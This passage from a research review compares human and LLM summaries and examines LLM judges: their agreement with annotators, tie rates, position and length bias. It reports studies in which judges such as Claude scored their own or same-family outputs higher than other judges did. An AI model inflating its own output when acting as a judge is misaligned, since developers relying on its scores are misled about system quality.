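| CNNSum | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| SciNews | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| VISTA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EurLexSum | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The new summaries did slightly better everywhere, so the original result probably did not depend on unusually good references. The increases are small for 24 samples, though, and do not establish that the published references understate what people can do. The result for novels is also hard to believe. The workers' synopses beat those of models that had the full text, even though the workers had two hours per sample, less than half the time needed to read 100,000 characters at 400 a minute. Workers could consult Wikipedia and books, which may have helped.

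The rule for outside facts also explains part of the reversal. Pu and colleagues counted any statement missing from the source as an error, even if it was true. Across the five tasks, annotators found 151 errors in the human references and 43 in GPT-4's summaries. Based on the paper's percentages, about 107 of the human errors and 17 of GPT-4's were such additions. If all of these additions had been true and the annotators had accepted them, the human references would still have had more errors, 44 to GPT-4's 26.

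The choice of annotators may matter as well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the freelancers and the model came out about equal overall, but individual annotators consistently preferred one or the other. If readers differ like this, a researcher's choice of annotators can determine which side wins. In the June study, an expert who preferred the style of either the human or the model synopses would have tended to pass applicants with the same preference.

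Longer sources probably also favoured human summaries. On SciNews, their lead on informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 for the longest third. Source length cannot fully explain the lead, because human summaries also led on DiverseSumm, which consists of news.

Some earlier evidence for the models was weaker than it seemed. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), model summaries of research papers won 83% of the votes for best summary, but they would have won 67% by chance because evaluators chose between two model summaries and one human summary. The test covered only 30 samples, and the paper does not claim that the models' summaries were superior.

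Poor references seem the best-supported explanation for the 2023 results, since the model's lead disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced them. The June result is good evidence that carefully screened annotators preferred human summaries of long and difficult sources to those of models available in spring 2026. By September, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) was testing newer models, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as judges of faithfulness, and the same gap may not exist for their summaries.

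### How often LLM judges agreed with people

The June researchers also used the five models as judges, with the same definitions and scales as the annotators. On the samples that people had judged, they counted how often each model preferred the same summary of a pair as the majority of annotators:

| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% |
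| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Every judge agreed with people more often on informativeness, perhaps because the annotators had passed a test that favoured a shared view of what was important.

The faithfulness column partly reflects overall quality, because the researchers used each judge's overall ranking to break ties in the faithfulness scores. A judge has only five possible scores for six summaries, so at least two must tie. If a judge gives three summaries a 4 and three a 5, then 6 of the 15 pairs are tied, and the overall ranking decides 40% of the faithfulness verdicts. Because the ties are broken, the agreement figures cannot show whether a judge recognises two summaries as equally faithful.

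When they compared systems, the researchers left out each model's scores for its own summaries. Human summaries led Claude's on faithfulness by 0.49 points without Claude's own scores and by 0.26 with them. Claude's score is one of five in the average, so the 0.23-point difference implies that Claude scored its own summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other four judges did. The same calculation gives 1.0 for Qwen and 0.3 for Kimi. These estimates assume that both comparisons used all five judges' scores for the human summaries. Some of the difference may be general leniency, since a judge that scores all summaries highly will also score its own highly.

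Other studies disagree about how much LLM judges really favour their own output. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found differences in both directions among ten newer judges, but these differences disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even after corrections for generosity and the order of the answers. Hiding the models' names helped very little. Until these results are reconciled, leaving out a model's verdicts on itself is a simple safeguard.

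An LLM judge may also favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models on general questions, with no model judging its own answers. On average, a model's share of wins was still 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from its own family, which adds about 13 points to a net win rate. The June study largely avoided this problem because its five judges came from five companies, so excluding the scores a model gave itself also excluded any from its family. A developer who uses a single judge can still get a biased result if the judge is from the same family as the new system but not the baseline.

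### How often LLM judges declare a tie

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. None were summaries, but the result is relevant to anyone asking an LLM judge for better, tie or worse judgments. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, with "tie" as an option, it declared a tie in 3.9% of cases. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the scores were equal in 59.8%.

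Many of the ties in the separate scores hid real differences in quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so it often gave the same score to answers of somewhat different quality. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it almost always chose a winner, and its choices were correct 78.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 66% for close pairs.

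Other human and automatic judges have had very different tie rates. *BayesJudge* (2026) adds a tie rate for people who scored summaries separately, by converting their SummEval ratings into comparisons between systems.

| Judge | Material | Method | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Landesberg) | Chatbot answers | Direct comparison | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 (Landesberg) | Chatbot answers | Separate scores | 59.8% |
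| Four open-weight families (Awuni and colleagues) | Chatbot answers | Direct comparison | 3.4% |
| Falcon 40B (Awuni and colleagues) | Chatbot answers | Direct comparison | 88.5% |
| SummEval annotators (*BayesJudge*) | News summaries | Separate scores | 14.7% |
| CLIFF judges, factual consistency | XSum summaries | Direct comparison | 66% |

The table can't show which tie rate is right, because the material differs too much. But a judge that almost never declares a tie seems badly suited to faithfulness, where people comparing two summaries often see no difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare each pair of answers 50 times. The models usually picked a winner, even though their average scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority.

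Researchers can find some of the hidden ties by showing each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues did this and counted a pair as a tie if the judge chose a different winner the second time. Their judges had declared ties in only 3.4% of cases, but they changed their choice in 55.4% of the pairs when the order was reversed. This method removes verdicts that depend only on position, but it also discards any real, if weak, preference in those pairs.

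Swapping the order of the summaries does not remove a preference that stays the same in both orders, such as a liking for longer summaries. Suppose two systems summarise 300 articles and are equally faithful on 240 of them, with 30 wins each on the rest. People who declared ties correctly would report a net win rate of zero. An LLM judge that never declares a tie and picks the longer summary in 60% of the 240 equal pairs would give the wordier system 174 wins and 126 losses. That difference would be significant in a sign test (p < 0.01), and adding more articles would make the false result look more certain. To detect the bias, a developer can have people judge a sample of the same pairs and check which system the LLM judge favours in the pairs that people call ties.
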